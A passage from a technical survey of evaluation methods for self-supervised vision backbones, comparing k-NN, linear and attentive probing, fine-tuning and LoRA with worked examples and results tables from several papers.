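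k-NN is the more relevant test for someone who wants to find similar images in a collection, because that search also uses the distances between features directly. But it still measures performance only on particular classes. A supervised ViT-Small scores about five points higher than DINO's on ImageNet k-NN, yet DINO's features were better at retrieving photographs of the same Oxford landmark, with a mean average precision of 41.8% against 33.5% on the medium-difficulty set.

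### k-NN recipes differ too

k-NN has no learning rate, but published recipes still vary. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) uses k = 10. De Plaen and colleagues take a simple majority vote and report the better of k = 10 and k = 20. Kabra and colleagues use weighted votes and report the best of five values from 5 to 100. Kakogeorgiou, Gidaris and colleagues (2022), in *What to Hide from Your Students*, use k = 20 and add a harder version with only 1 to 20 labelled images per class. With one labelled image per class, no class can collect more than one vote, so the nearest image always decides.

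The choice of feature vector can affect k-NN accuracy much more than the choice of k. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) reports that k-NN accuracy for DINO's ViT-Base was 76.1% with the CLS token and 54.6% with the average of the patch tokens. DINO's loss applies only to the CLS token, so training doesn't directly encourage useful distances between patch averages. Switching from the CLS token to the average lowered linear-probe accuracy by only 6.1 points, because the probe could reweight the averaged features.

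Papers also report different scores for the same model. For an MAE ViT-Base, Lee and colleagues reported a k-NN accuracy of 27.3%, while Lowe and colleagues reported 46.0% and *Attention, Please!* reported 46.1%. For CAPI, a masked method that predicts which cluster each hidden patch belongs to, Lowe and colleagues reported 62.0% and *Attention, Please!* reported 76.7%. Lowe and colleagues take features from before the backbone's final normalisation layer, which may explain part of the CAPI gap.

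Normalisation could plausibly have such an effect, because cosine similarity is sensitive to anything that all the feature vectors share. Suppose each vector consists of a common part with squared length 9 and an individual part, at right angles to it, with squared length 1. If the individual parts of two neighbours have similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 with that of the test image, the full vectors have similarities of 0.98 and 0.92. At τ = 0.07, the closer neighbour's vote counts 2.4 times as much as the other's. Without the common part, it would count about 5,000 times as much. The common part doesn't change the order of the neighbours in this example, but it brings the weighted vote close to a majority vote. Subtracting the average feature vector would fix this without changing the best linear probe.

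### Positional noise in masked models

Masked models may do badly in k-NN partly because their patch tokens encode a patch's position as well as its content. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues, 2026) measured this positional information and removed it with SOAP, a method that requires no training.

1. Find the principal components of a backbone's patch tokens, which are the directions in which the tokens vary most.
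2. At each patch position, record how often each component is positive for real photographs, and how often for 50,000 synthetic images of noise.
3. Give a component a high score if the two frequencies agree and are close to 0 or 1. Such a component responds to position and ignores content.
4. Subtract the high-scoring components from every token.

For a token z, components v_d and weights w_d, the cleaned token is

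$$\hat{z} = z - \sum_d w_d\,(v_d^\top z)\,v_d$$

where w_d is close to zero for most components. Every model they tested that had masked prediction in its training had at least two components with scores above 0.75, their threshold for removal. The top two encoded left against right and top against bottom. DINO and a supervised model had none.

Removing the components raised k-NN accuracy from 59.3% to 60.6% for MAE and from 70.8% to 71.3% for CAPI. For DINOv2, DINOv3, iBOT and I-JEPA, the gains were below 0.3 points. Positional noise therefore accounts for little of MAE's weakness in classification. The small effect makes sense for image-level vectors, because every image has the same 196 positions, so averaging over them turns a purely positional signal into a constant. The noise does more harm when a method compares individual patches. On one test of separating the main object from its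 background, SOAP raised CAPI's overlap with the correct region from 66.1% to 78.1%.

Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues avoided trained readouts because a linear layer can learn to cancel the positional directions, which would hide the noise. Someone who plans to train a classifier anyway therefore has less reason to worry about that noise.

Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues got a k-NN baseline of 59.3% for MAE by classifying each patch separately and combining the predictions, with weights based on how uncertain each one was. This is about 13 points higher than the scores Lowe and colleagues got by comparing whole-image vectors. Some of the information that whole-image k-NN misses in MAE seems to be present in individual patches and lost when a single vector has to represent the whole image.

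### The case against averaging

In *Context Autoencoder for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022) introduced CAE, a form of masked image modelling that predicts the features of hidden patches as well as their content. They similarly argue that linear probing on averaged patch features is unfair to masked models, because an ImageNet label describes only some of the patches in a photograph. Masked training needs good features for every patch, including background such as the lawn behind a dog, while contrastive training can concentrate on the object in the middle. This is because most random crops of an ImageNet photograph contain part of that object.

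Chen and colleagues consider the CLS token unsuitable too. In a masked model, it collects information that helps the backbone compute patch features, and training does not tie it to the patches that match the label.

The effect of averaging follows from the linearity of the probe. If x₁ to x_N are the patch tokens, then

$$W\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} x_n\right) + b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\left(Wx_n + b\right)$$

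A linear probe on the average of the patch features is the same as a linear classifier applied to every patch, with the scores then averaged. Suppose a dog covers 39 of 196 patches and a sofa fills the rest. If each dog patch scores 3 points higher for "dog" than for "sofa", and each sofa patch scores 1 point higher for "sofa", the average score is 0.2 points higher for "sofa".

This example exaggerates the problem, because a transformer's attention layers mix information among patches, and a sofa token may also encode the presence of a dog. How much it does depends on the pretraining, so averaging could hurt some methods and not others.

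### Learning where to look

Attentive probing replaces the equal weights with learned ones. Its simplest form has one trainable vector u, the query, with the same dimension as a patch token.

1. Score each patch by its inner product with the query, uᵀxₙ.
2. Turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one, using the softmax function.
3. Add up the patch tokens in proportion to their weights.
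4. Apply a linear classifier to the result.

In symbols,

$$a_n = \frac{\exp(u^\top x_n)}{\sum_{m}\exp(u^\top x_m)}, \qquad y = \sum_n a_n x_n, \qquad s = Wy + b$$

The evaluator trains u, W and b together on the labelled images. If u is zero, all the weights are equal and the method reduces to average pooling. In the photograph of the dog on the sofa, suppose the query has an inner product of 3 with each dog patch and 0 with each sofa patch. The dog patches then get 83% of the weight, compared with 20% under average pooling, and the final score favours "dog" by 2.3 points.

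The query is the same for every image, so it can't be set to match a dog in one and a car in another. It can only match something common to labelled objects, such as being in the foreground. Using several queries relaxes this limit. Each query produces its own set of weights, and the probe joins the resulting vectors before classification.

Learning the weights makes the result less reliable because the loss is no longer convex. The vector u affects the class scores through an exponential and also multiplies the effect of W. The result can therefore depend on the starting weights, unlike that of a fully trained linear probe.

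### V-JEPA, AIM and efficient probing

Most attentive probes add trainable matrices to this basic form. *Attention, Please!* writes many of these probes in a common notation. Each of the M queries, or heads, has a matrix W_V that transforms the patch tokens before the weighted sum, and some versions also have a matrix W_K that transforms them before scoring. Three versions are as follows, where e_jn is the score that query j gives to patch n and a_jn is the weight after softmax.

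AIM, a method that predicts an image's patches in sequence, uses batch normalisation (BN):

$$e_{jn} = q_j^\top W_{K_j}\,\mathrm{BN}(x_n), \qquad y_j = \sum_n a_{jn} W_{V_j}\,\mathrm{BN}(x_n)$$

V-JEPA, a video version of I-JEPA, uses layer normalisation (LN), transforms the query as well, and passes the joined vectors through another matrix W_P and a small nonlinear network φ:

$$e_{jn} = (W_{Q_j}u)^\top W_{K_j}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_n), \qquad y_j = \sum_n a_{jn} W_{V_j}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_n), \qquad y = \varphi\left(W_P\,[y_1; \dots; y_M]\right)$$

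Efficient probing (EP), which the paper proposes, has no W_K:

$$e_{jn} = u_j^\top x_n, \qquad y_j = \sum_n a_{jn} W_{V_j} x_n$$

EP can drop W_K without losing anything. Leaving normalisation aside, the term qᵀW_K x in AIM's formula equals (W_Kᵀq)ᵀx, where W_Kᵀq is a vector with the same dimension as a patch token. EP learns that vector directly. For a ViT-Base with 12 queries, this takes 12 × 768 = 9,216 parameters, while AIM uses about 591,000 to compute its attention scores.

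The table compares the forms on an MAE ViT-Base. AbMILP, the first attentive probe listed, is the single-query version without W_K or W_V. The V-JEPA parameter count assumes that the hidden layer of φ is four times as wide as the features, as is usual in transformers.

| Readout | Parameters, including classifier | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the patch average | 769,000 | 66.7 |
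| AbMILP, 1 query | 769,769 | 71.7 |
| AIM, 12 heads | 1.95 million | 75.1 |
| EP, 12 queries | 1.37 million | 75.1 |
| EP, 32 queries | 1.38 million | 75.6 |
| V-JEPA form | about 7.9 million | 74.1 |

The equal scores of AIM and EP with 12 queries are consistent with the algebra. The V-JEPA form has the most parameters and the lowest accuracy of the multi-query probes, so extra components after the attention step don't help here. W_V does help, since removing it from EP with 12 queries lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 72.1%.

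### Fifteen methods under three readouts

*Attention, Please!* compares k-NN, linear probing and EP with 32 queries on models from 15 pretraining methods, including masked and joint-embedding methods, image-text models and image generators. All the ImageNet probes trained for 90 epochs with the same learning rate. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Backbone | k-NN | Linear | Attentive (EP) | Gain over linear |
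|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ViT-B/16 | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 7.9 |
| SimMIM | ViT-B/16 | 15.1 | 51.5 | 65.1 | 13.6 |
| CAPI | ViT-L/14 | 76.7 | 81.5 | 83.6 | 2.1 |
| BYOL | ResNet-50 | 64.8 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 0.8 |
| DINO | ViT-B/16 | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 0.5 |
| DINOv2 | ViT-L/14 | 83.5 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 0.4 |
| DINOv3 | ViT-L/16 | 85.3 | 86.6 | 87.1 | 0.5 |
| CLIP | ViT-L/14 | 77.2 | 82.3 | 83.4 | 1.1 |
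| SigLIP | ViT-L/16 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 2.0 |
| DiT | DiT-XL/2 | 8.3 | 32.7 | 57.0 | 24.3 |

CLIP and SigLIP learn by matching images to captions. DiT is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

The gains from attention are largest for models that were not trained to produce a good vector for the whole image, as Chen and colleagues' argument predicts. Attention adds only half a point for DINO, which was trained to produce one. Gains that small could also come from how the probes were trained, because a shared learning rate may suit one kind of probe better than the other.

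Attentive probing also changes the ranking. MAE's ViT-Base trails BYOL by 6.6 points with a linear probe but leads it by 0.5 with an attentive one. CAPI goes from 0.8 points behind CLIP to 0.2 points ahead. *Attention, Please!* presents these reversals as a challenge to the view that masked models are weaker, but they are limited evidence against it. CAPI's lead is 100 validation images, which is within sampling noise if the two models' predictions differ on at least 8% of images. MAE's lead over BYOL is less likely to be noise, but its backbone has nearly four times as many parameters as BYOL's.

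MAE scores far below BYOL without attentive probing but close to it with attentive probing. This narrowing of the gap is better evidence than the change of order.

In one comparison, EP reached at least 97% of its final accuracy within ten epochs on every model except MAE, where it reached only 60.0%. An evaluator who stopped training then would wrongly conclude that attention makes MAE worse.

### Side-by-side scores in 2026

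Lowe and colleagues tested several methods on the same architectures, which makes their comparison fairer. Their own method, Bootleg, uses masking and predicts features from several layers of a second network at once. They trained linear and attentive probes for 20 epochs with 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and reported the best score for each type of probe.

The table gives their results in percent. The linear score is the better of the scores obtained with the CLS token and with the patch average. The attentive probe has the same form as V-JEPA's. iNat21 is the 2021 edition of iNaturalist, with 10,000 species.

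| Model | Backbone | ImageNet k-NN (average / CLS) | ImageNet linear | ImageNet attentive | iNat21 linear | iNat21 attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ViT-B/16 | 45.2 / 46.0 | 67.2 | 76.0 | 43.3 | 70.7 |
| Bootleg | ViT-B/16 | 66.0 / 72.2 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 58.3 | 74.2 |
| DINO | ViT-B/16 | 54.6 / 76.1 | 77.5 | 77.7 | 63.7 | 70.1 |
| MAE | ViT-L/16 | 41.3 / 58.3 | 75.5 | 79.5 | 51.8 | 76.3 |
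| iBOT | ViT-L/16 | 55.0 / 78.2 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 66.5 | 74.3 |
| CAPI | ViT-L/14 | 62.0 / – | 77.6 | 83.2 | 47.6 | 80.7 |

The reversals on iNat21 are much clearer than those on ImageNet. With a ViT-Large, MAE trails iBOT by 14.7 points in linear probing but leads it by 2.0 in attentive probing. CAPI goes from 18.9 points behind iBOT to 6.4 ahead, although its smaller patches and much longer pretraining give it an advantage. Telling similar species apart often depends on a small part of the image, such as a beak or a leaf edge, so averaging probably hurts accuracy more on iNat21.

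An attentive probe doesn't always score higher than a linear probe. For iBOT's ViT-Large on ImageNet, Lowe and colleagues' attentive probe scored 1.1 points lower. Their probe also receives the CLS token, so it could have nearly matched the linear probe by learning to put almost all its weight on that token. The lower score is probably due to overfitting or incomplete training, and is weak evidence about the quality of iBOT's features.

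### Whether the probe learns the task itself

A linear probe is too weak to recognise objects by itself, so its accuracy depends heavily on the features. This is less true of an attentive probe, which is more powerful. If one scores 76% on MAE's features, some of that accuracy may be due to the probe.

Researchers who study language models have debated for years how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the features and how much from what the probe itself learns. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 as a check. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The features can't contain these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang recommended probes that do well on the real task and badly on the control. Probes with hidden layers (MLP probes) tended to do well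 on both.

The check doesn't transfer directly to photographs. Words recur in new sentences, so a memorised label is still useful at test time, but no validation photograph appears in ImageNet's training set. Accuracy on held-out images therefore already rules out pure memorisation. A flexible probe could still compute useful features that the backbone didn't provide, just as adding the product of two features solved the four-cluster example.

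One reply is that an attentive probe can beat a linear probe while using fewer parameters. *Attention, Please!* reports an EP probe with 48 queries and an output of 96 numbers, two per query. It has about 208,000 parameters, with 36,864 in the queries, 73,728 in W_V and 97,000 in the classifier. On MAE's ViT-Base it reached 70.3%, compared with 67.7% for a linear probe with 769,000 parameters.

Linear probes also vary in size by more than this. BYOL's ResNet-50 uses a linear probe with 2.05 million parameters, while MAE outscored it using an EP probe with only 1.38 million. If parameter count were a decisive objection, it would also apply to many of the linear scores in the benchmark record.

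But a small probe can compute something that a larger linear one cannot. Suppose each image has two patches, with tokens (p, r) and (−p, −r), where p and r are each +1 or −1, and the class depends on the product pr. The average token is always zero, so a linear probe on it does no better than chance. Even a linear probe on all four numbers gets at most 75%, as in the four-cluster example. A single query with two parameters, (10, 0), puts nearly all its weight on the token whose first number is +1, and the second number of that token is exactly pr. A linear classifier on the result gets every image right.

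The 208,000-parameter result counters the suspicion that attentive probes do better because they have more parameters to fit the training labels, but it doesn't show that these probes only read out what the backbone has already made explicit.

AbMILP, a single-query probe, adds 769 parameters to a linear probe on the patch average and gains 5.0 points on MAE. Replacing its simple scoring rule with a three-layer network adds another 1.18 million parameters but only 1.1 more points. With one query for all 1,000 classes, the probe has little room to learn what each class looks like, so most of the 5-point gain probably comes from ignoring the background.

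A probe trained on one dataset also helps on others. *Attention, Please!* trained EP on Food-101, whose labels are dishes, and used the probe's output vectors for k-NN on ImageNet. Accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 46.1% for MAE's original features. Training on a dataset of car models instead gave 51.7%. A probe can't learn most of ImageNet's classes from labels for dishes or cars, so it must have learned something general about how to use MAE's features. The patch-by-patch k-NN result of 59.3%, which required no training, supports this conclusion.

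The strongest evidence for the objection comes from the middle of the network. On the sixth of MAE's twelve blocks, EP reached 69.6%, compared with 45.8% for a linear probe on the same block and 67.7% for a linear probe on the finished backbone. The information was already present halfway through, but the probe helped make it usable, and by this measure it added more accuracy than the last six blocks did. An attentive score for a final layer may include some of the same help, so it's safest to read it as the accuracy of the backbone and that particular probe together. Reporting the linear and single-query scores beside it would show how much each addition to the probe contributed.

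## Fine-tuning as a rival measure

Fine-tuning measures how good the pretrained weights are as a starting point rather than how good the features are without further training, so it can reverse the ranking that linear probing gives. With a ViT-Base, MAE trails DINO by 9.6 points in linear probing (67.7% against 77.3%) but leads it by 0.8 points after fine-tuning (83.6% against 82.8%).

The lowest loss that fine-tuning can reach doesn't depend on the pretraining, whereas in linear probing it does. Kumar et al. (2022) point out in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same loss and differ only in their starting weights. Pretraining can therefore help fine-tuning only by changing which of the many low-loss solutions training finds.

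This makes a network trained from random weights the natural baseline. He and colleagues got 82.3% accuracy with a ViT-Base trained that way on ImageNet's labels. Pretraining with MAE raised this by 1.3 points, and pretraining with DINO by only 0.5. MAE helped a ViT-Large more, raising accuracy from 82.6% to 85.9%.

### Full, partial and few-label fine-tuning

In full fine-tuning, the evaluator puts a new linear classifier on the backbone and trains every weight. Kaiming He and colleagues train for 100 epochs with a ViT-Base and 50 with larger models, using much heavier augmentation than in linear probing. They also give each block a learning rate 0.75 times that of the block above it. In a ViT-Large, which has 24 blocks, the first block's learning rate is about a thousandth of the classifier's, so full fine-tuning probably changes the later blocks far more than the early ones.

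Partial fine-tuning trains the classifier and only the last few blocks of the backbone. It is the same as linear probing if no blocks are trained, and full fine-tuning if all of them are.

Few-label fine-tuning trains the whole network, but on only 10% or 1% of the labels, which for ImageNet means about 128 or 13 images per class. The pretrained weights matter more because the network can't learn much from so few labels. Retraining the backbone also adds less than it does with all the labels. For an MAE ViT-Base, *Attention, Please!* reports that an attentive probe closes half the gap between linear probing and fine-tuning when training uses all the labels, and three quarters of the gap when it uses 5%.

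Short fine-tuning runs, like linear probing, are sensitive to the scale of a model's features. Marks and colleagues fine-tuned MaskFeat, whose features are badly scaled, with and without batch normalisation before the classifier. Normalisation made little difference in long runs on large datasets but raised accuracy substantially in short runs on small ones. Training can correct the scale without normalisation if it has enough steps, but a run on 1% of ImageNet may well be too short.

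### The masked autoencoder argument

Balestriero and colleagues credit the MAE paper with bringing fine-tuning back as the main measure of self-supervised models. In that paper, Kaiming He and colleagues argued that linear and fine-tuned accuracy are "largely uncorrelated", and that linear probing misses features that are strong but nonlinear. Most later papers on masked models also used fine-tuning as their main measure, and some stopped reporting linear probing altogether.

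The first evidence comes from experiments that changed one part of MAE at a time. Across 19 versions of a ViT-Large, linear accuracy ranges from 59.6% to 73.9%, but fine-tuned accuracy only from 82.8% to 85.4%. Shrinking the decoder to one block lowers linear accuracy by 8 points but fine-tuned accuracy by only 0.1, because fine-tuning can retrain the backbone's last layers for recognition.

"Largely uncorrelated" is a bit too strong for these results. The rank correlation between linear and fine-tuned scores is about 0.35, and the version with the best linear accuracy is also the best after fine-tuning. Sixteen of the 19 fine-tuned scores lie within one point of each other, so noise would hide part of any relationship.

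The table compares methods by the ImageNet accuracy, in percent, of ViT-Base models pretrained on ImageNet-1k, as collected in *Attention, Please!*. The fine-tuned scores come from the developers' own papers, so the fine-tuning recipes differ somewhat. BEiT v2 is a masked method that predicts a discrete code for each hidden patch.

| Method | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
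| SimMIM | 51.5 | 83.8 | 32.3 |
| MAE | 67.7 | 83.6 | 15.9 |
| DINO | 77.3 | 82.8 | 5.5 |
| iBOT | 78.7 | 84.0 | 5.3 |
| BEiT v2 | 79.0 | 85.0 | 6.0 |

A linear probe on SimMIM's features classifies only about half the images correctly, yet after fine-tuning the same model scores a percentage point higher than DINO. Someone who planned to fine-tune but chose a model by linear accuracy would have rejected SimMIM. iBOT and BEiT v2 also use masked prediction but do well on both measures, so masked training evidently doesn't require a trade-off between them.

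The reversal also seems to depend on the size of the model. MAE's fine-tuned accuracy is 1.8 points above MoCo v3's with a ViT-Large (85.9% against 84.1%) and 0.4 points above with a ViT-Base. *Masked Image Modeling with Denoising Contrast* (2022) reports that MAE is behind with a ViT-Small, at 80.9% against 81.4%. The ViT-Small MAE was pretrained for half as many epochs as the larger MAE models, which may account for some of the deficit.

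*Masked Image Modeling with Denoising Contrast* goes further than He and colleagues and calls linear probing "inapplicable" to purely masked methods, because their designers don't aim for linearly separable features. This seems wrong as a general rule. Someone who plans to keep the backbone frozen needs to know that a linear classifier does badly on its features, whatever its designers intended.

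### Training half a block

If MAE's features are strong but nonlinear, a small nonlinear readout should recover much of the accuracy that a linear probe misses. Kaiming He and colleagues tested this by unfreezing the layers of their ViT-Large, starting from the top.

| Trained parts | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Classifier only (linear probing) | 73.5 |
| Classifier and the MLP half of the last block | 79.1 |
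| Classifier and the whole last block | 81.0 |
| Everything | 84.9 |

Training four or six of the 24 blocks brought accuracy close to that of full fine-tuning. Training fewer blocks required more epochs, so He and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 200 epochs for each number of blocks and kept the best result.

The second row is the most informative. The MLP in a transformer block processes each token separately, and He and colleagues classify images from the CLS token, so training the last MLP is much like putting a small nonlinear classifier on a single vector. Unlike the gain from an attentive probe, the 5.6-point gain here can't come from giving more weight to the right patches. This suggests that the vector already held class information that a linear classifier could not use.

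However, an MLP of this size has about 8.4 million weights, compared with 1 million in the linear classifier, and it may learn some of the recognition itself. The comparison with MoCo v3 partly addresses this objection. MoCo v3's ViT-Large has higher linear accuracy, at 77.6%, but it falls behind MAE when one block is trainable and is 2.6 points behind with four. Both models get the same extra capacity, so capacity alone would not put MAE ahead.

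Balestriero and colleagues mention another explanation from the literature, that contrastive models are less "optimization friendly". If so, MAE could do better after fine-tuning because its weights are easier to train further, even if its features contain no more information than a contrastive model's. Partial fine-tuning can't easily separate this explanation from the claim that MAE's features contain more, because it also starts from the pretrained weights and updates millions of them. A better test would be to save the frozen features of both models and train the same nonlinear classifier on each set, starting from random weights.

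### Does the architecture explain the gap?

Marks and colleagues doubt that masked training is the cause. They plotted fine-tuned against linear accuracy for their 26 models and fitted a straight line. The masked models were all above the line, meaning they did better after fine-tuning than expected from their linear scores. But every other vision transformer was also above the line. All the masked models were transformers, while many of the joint-embedding models were ResNets.

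DINO and MoCo v3 appeared with both architectures, and both methods were below the line with ResNet-50 and above it with ViT-Base. Marks and colleagues conclude that the backbone, rather than the family of training method, explains the difference between linear and fine-tuned performance.

The two pairs show that changing the backbone can shift the balance between the scores while the method stays the same. They don't show which property of the backbone is responsible. It could be size, since a ViT-Base has more than three times as many parameters as a ResNet-50. The pairs also don't rule out an effect of the method. Testing for one would require a masked method trained on both architectures, and the 26 models didn't include one.

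Even on the same ViT-Base, fine-tuning adds 15.9 points to MAE and 5.5 to DINO, a difference that architecture can't explain. Fine-tuning adds 3.4 points to BYOL on a ResNet-50, about two fewer than it adds to DINO on a ViT-Base, which gives a rough idea of architecture's effect. Architecture therefore seems to explain some of MAE's gain, but not most of it.

Marks and colleagues' data are stronger evidence against the claim that the two measures are unrelated. Full fine-tuning had the lowest average rank correlation with the ImageNet protocols they compared, but that average was still 0.79. Some of the correlation may come from mixing architectures, since a larger backbone tends to score higher on every test.

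### How fine-tuning distorts features

Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy than linear probing on new images that resemble the training set. Kumar and colleagues found that it often gives lower accuracy on different kinds of images, such as sketches when the training images were photographs. They attribute this to fine-tuning changing the backbone's features for some inputs but not others.

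A linear network with two inputs illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained backbone computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature already equals the correct output. The readout multiplies this feature by a single weight v, and x₂ is zero in every training example.

Linear probing finds v = 1, which is correct for all inputs. Fine-tuning adjusts v, b₁ and b₂ together, starting from, say, v = 0. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, so b₂ never moves. Very small gradient steps on v and b₁ keep v² − b₁² constant, at its starting value of −1, and training stops when the product vb₁ equals 1:

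$$v^2 - b_1^2 = -1, \quad v b_1 = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \approx 0.79, \quad b_1 \approx 1.27$$

The network now fits the training examples exactly. But for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it outputs vb₂ = 0.79 instead of 1. The readout v adapted to a feature that grew along x₁, so it is too small along x₂, where the feature stayed the same. Stopping earlier wouldn't help, because v only rises from 0 to 0.79.

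Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks whose training data do not cover every input direction. As the pretrained features approach perfection, linear probing's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's, no matter when fine-tuning stops. On data like the training set, fine-tuning does better if the features are imperfect, because it can correct them for those inputs and linear probing cannot.

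The example also suggests a remedy. If v starts at 1, the value that linear probing finds, the training loss is already zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. With a real network, the evaluator first trains a linear probe, then fine-tunes the backbone and the trained classifier together. Because the classifier starts out nearly right, fine-tuning tends to change the backbone less.

### Ten tests on shifted data

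Kumar and colleagues tried all three procedures on real networks, training on six datasets and testing on ten shifted ones. They used a CLIP ViT-Base for ImageNet and ResNet-50s pretrained in various ways for the rest. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Procedure | Test images like the training set | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
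| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The two exceptions were ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, which closely imitate the original test sets. On ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet objects in forms such as paintings and cartoons, linear probing scored 70.6% and fine-tuning 52.4%, although fine-tuning was 2 points better on ImageNet itself.

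About a third of the average gap comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where models were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Linear probing scored 24 points higher than fine-tuning there. It also scored higher on test sketches, which suggests that the training set of around 20,000 images was too small for fine-tuning to work well. Without DomainNet, the average gap falls from 6.9 points to 5.0.

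Overfitting to the training distribution doesn't seem to fully explain why fine-tuning is less accurate than linear probing on shifted data. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate using the shifted test data, which unrealistically favours fine-tuning, it averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

Direct measurements of distortion support the linear theory less strongly. In the theory, features don't move at all in directions the training data doesn't cover. But on a dataset of 17 kinds of animal, fine-tuning moved the features of images like the training set only 13% further than those of shifted images. As predicted, probing before fine-tuning reduced both movements, making them about 20 times smaller.

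The result also depends on good features. With an older MoCo model, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse, fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted animal images and linear probing scored 66%.

These experiments show that a fine-tuned ImageNet score can be high even when the features are damaged, because the validation images are so similar to the training images. The experiments compare two ways of using one backbone, so they don't show that linear accuracy ranks backbones better than fine-tuned accuracy does.

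### Models too large to fine-tune

Fine-tuned scores have become rare for the strongest models. The comparison in *Attention, Please!* gives no fine-tuned score for any model pretrained on more than ImageNet-1k, including DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. The paper calls full fine-tuning unsustainable at scale.

Fine-tuning is harder to run than linear probing because it needs more memory and more computation in every step. With AdamW, the usual optimiser, each trainable weight requires storing the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, that is 16 bytes per weight, or 112 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters, before counting the intermediate results that backpropagation needs. Fine-tuning also produces a separate copy of the backbone for each task, whereas many linear classifiers can share a frozen one.

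There is also less to gain from fine-tuning. A linear probe on DINOv3's ViT-Large scores 86.6% on ImageNet, higher than the 85.9% MAE's ViT-Large reaches after full fine-tuning, although DINOv3 was pretrained on far more data.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise between the two. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

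If W is d by d, then B is d by r and A is r by d, where the rank r is a small number such as 8. For a 768 by 768 matrix in a ViT-Base, using r = 8 means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. The correction can change the layer's output only along r directions.

*Attention, Please!* tested more than 40 LoRA settings on an MAE ViT-Base, varying the rank, the layers and the matrices within each layer. The best reached 76.7% on ImageNet with 1.95 million trainable parameters, including the classifier. This is a little over halfway from linear probing (67.7%) to full fine-tuning (83.6%). Adding an attentive probe to a smaller LoRA setting gave 77.0% with 850,000 parameters.

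LoRA cuts most of the optimiser's memory use but a smaller share of the computation. Gradients must still pass back through the backbone, and the features change during training, so an evaluator can't save them once and reuse them.

LoRA might also distort pretrained features less than full fine-tuning does. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion* argues that training only selected parts of a model can preserve pretrained information and improve results on shifted data. The evidence for LoRA on MAE is mixed. *Attention, Please!* used LoRA to tune the backbone on photographs of cars, then tested its features with k-NN on other datasets. Accuracy barely changed on ImageNet, from 46.1% to 45.8%, and rose on Food-101 from 28.8% to 38.7%. An attentive probe trained on the same cars gave higher accuracy on both, at 51.7% and 42.0%, while LoRA did better on the cars. So LoRA didn't ruin the general features,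 but it specialised them more than a probe on a frozen backbone would.

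## What linear accuracy predicts about other tasks

Models that score higher in linear probing on ImageNet usually score higher at classifying photographs from other datasets. The correlation is weaker for tasks that depend on where things are in an image, such as outlining every object, and models with higher linear accuracy sometimes do worse on these tasks. This matters because few people who download a backbone want to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

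Researchers have doubted that linear accuracy predicts performance on other tasks for almost as long as the benchmark has existed. *Probing the State of the Art* (2019) tested five networks, three self-supervised and two supervised, on temporal activity localisation (finding when an action starts and ends in a video). The networks ranked differently on this task than on linear classification. This shows that the rankings can differ, but five networks are too few to measure how strongly they are related.

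### Thirteen models on forty tasks

Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020) ran a much larger test in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* They downloaded 13 self-supervised models and a supervised one, and tested them on 40 tasks. All 14 were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, so differences in model size could not create a correlation.

The researchers correlated the models' scores on each task with the models' ImageNet accuracy. They first converted each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for much more than a rise from 50% to 51%. In the few-shot tasks, a classifier received 20 labelled images from each of five classes, then assigned each new image to the class whose average feature vector was nearest to the image's own.

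| Task | Trained part | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, 11 datasets | Linear classifier | 0.72 (aircraft) to 0.98 (pets) |
| Classification, same datasets | Whole network | 0.63 (PASCAL VOC) to 0.96 (flowers) |
| Few-shot, 10 of the same datasets | None | 0.42 (aircraft) to 0.88 (food) |
| Few-shot, crop diseases | None | 0.69 |
| Few-shot, satellite images | None | 0.66 |
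| Few-shot, chest X-rays | None | 0.52 |
| Few-shot, skin lesions | None | 0.05 |
| Object detection, loose boxes | Detector and last part of backbone | 0.79 |
| Object detection, tight boxes | Detector and last part of backbone | 0.37 |
| Surface direction at each pixel | Decoder | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Segmentation | Whole network | 0.19 |

ImageNet accuracy was a good predictor of performance on ordinary classification with plenty of labels. The three best self-supervised models on ImageNet (SwAV, DeepCluster-v2 and BYOL) also had the three highest averages over the 11 datasets with a linear classifier. The supervised model was an exception, since it had the highest ImageNet accuracy (77.2%) but scored 43.6% on aircraft, against 54.5% for DeepCluster-v2.

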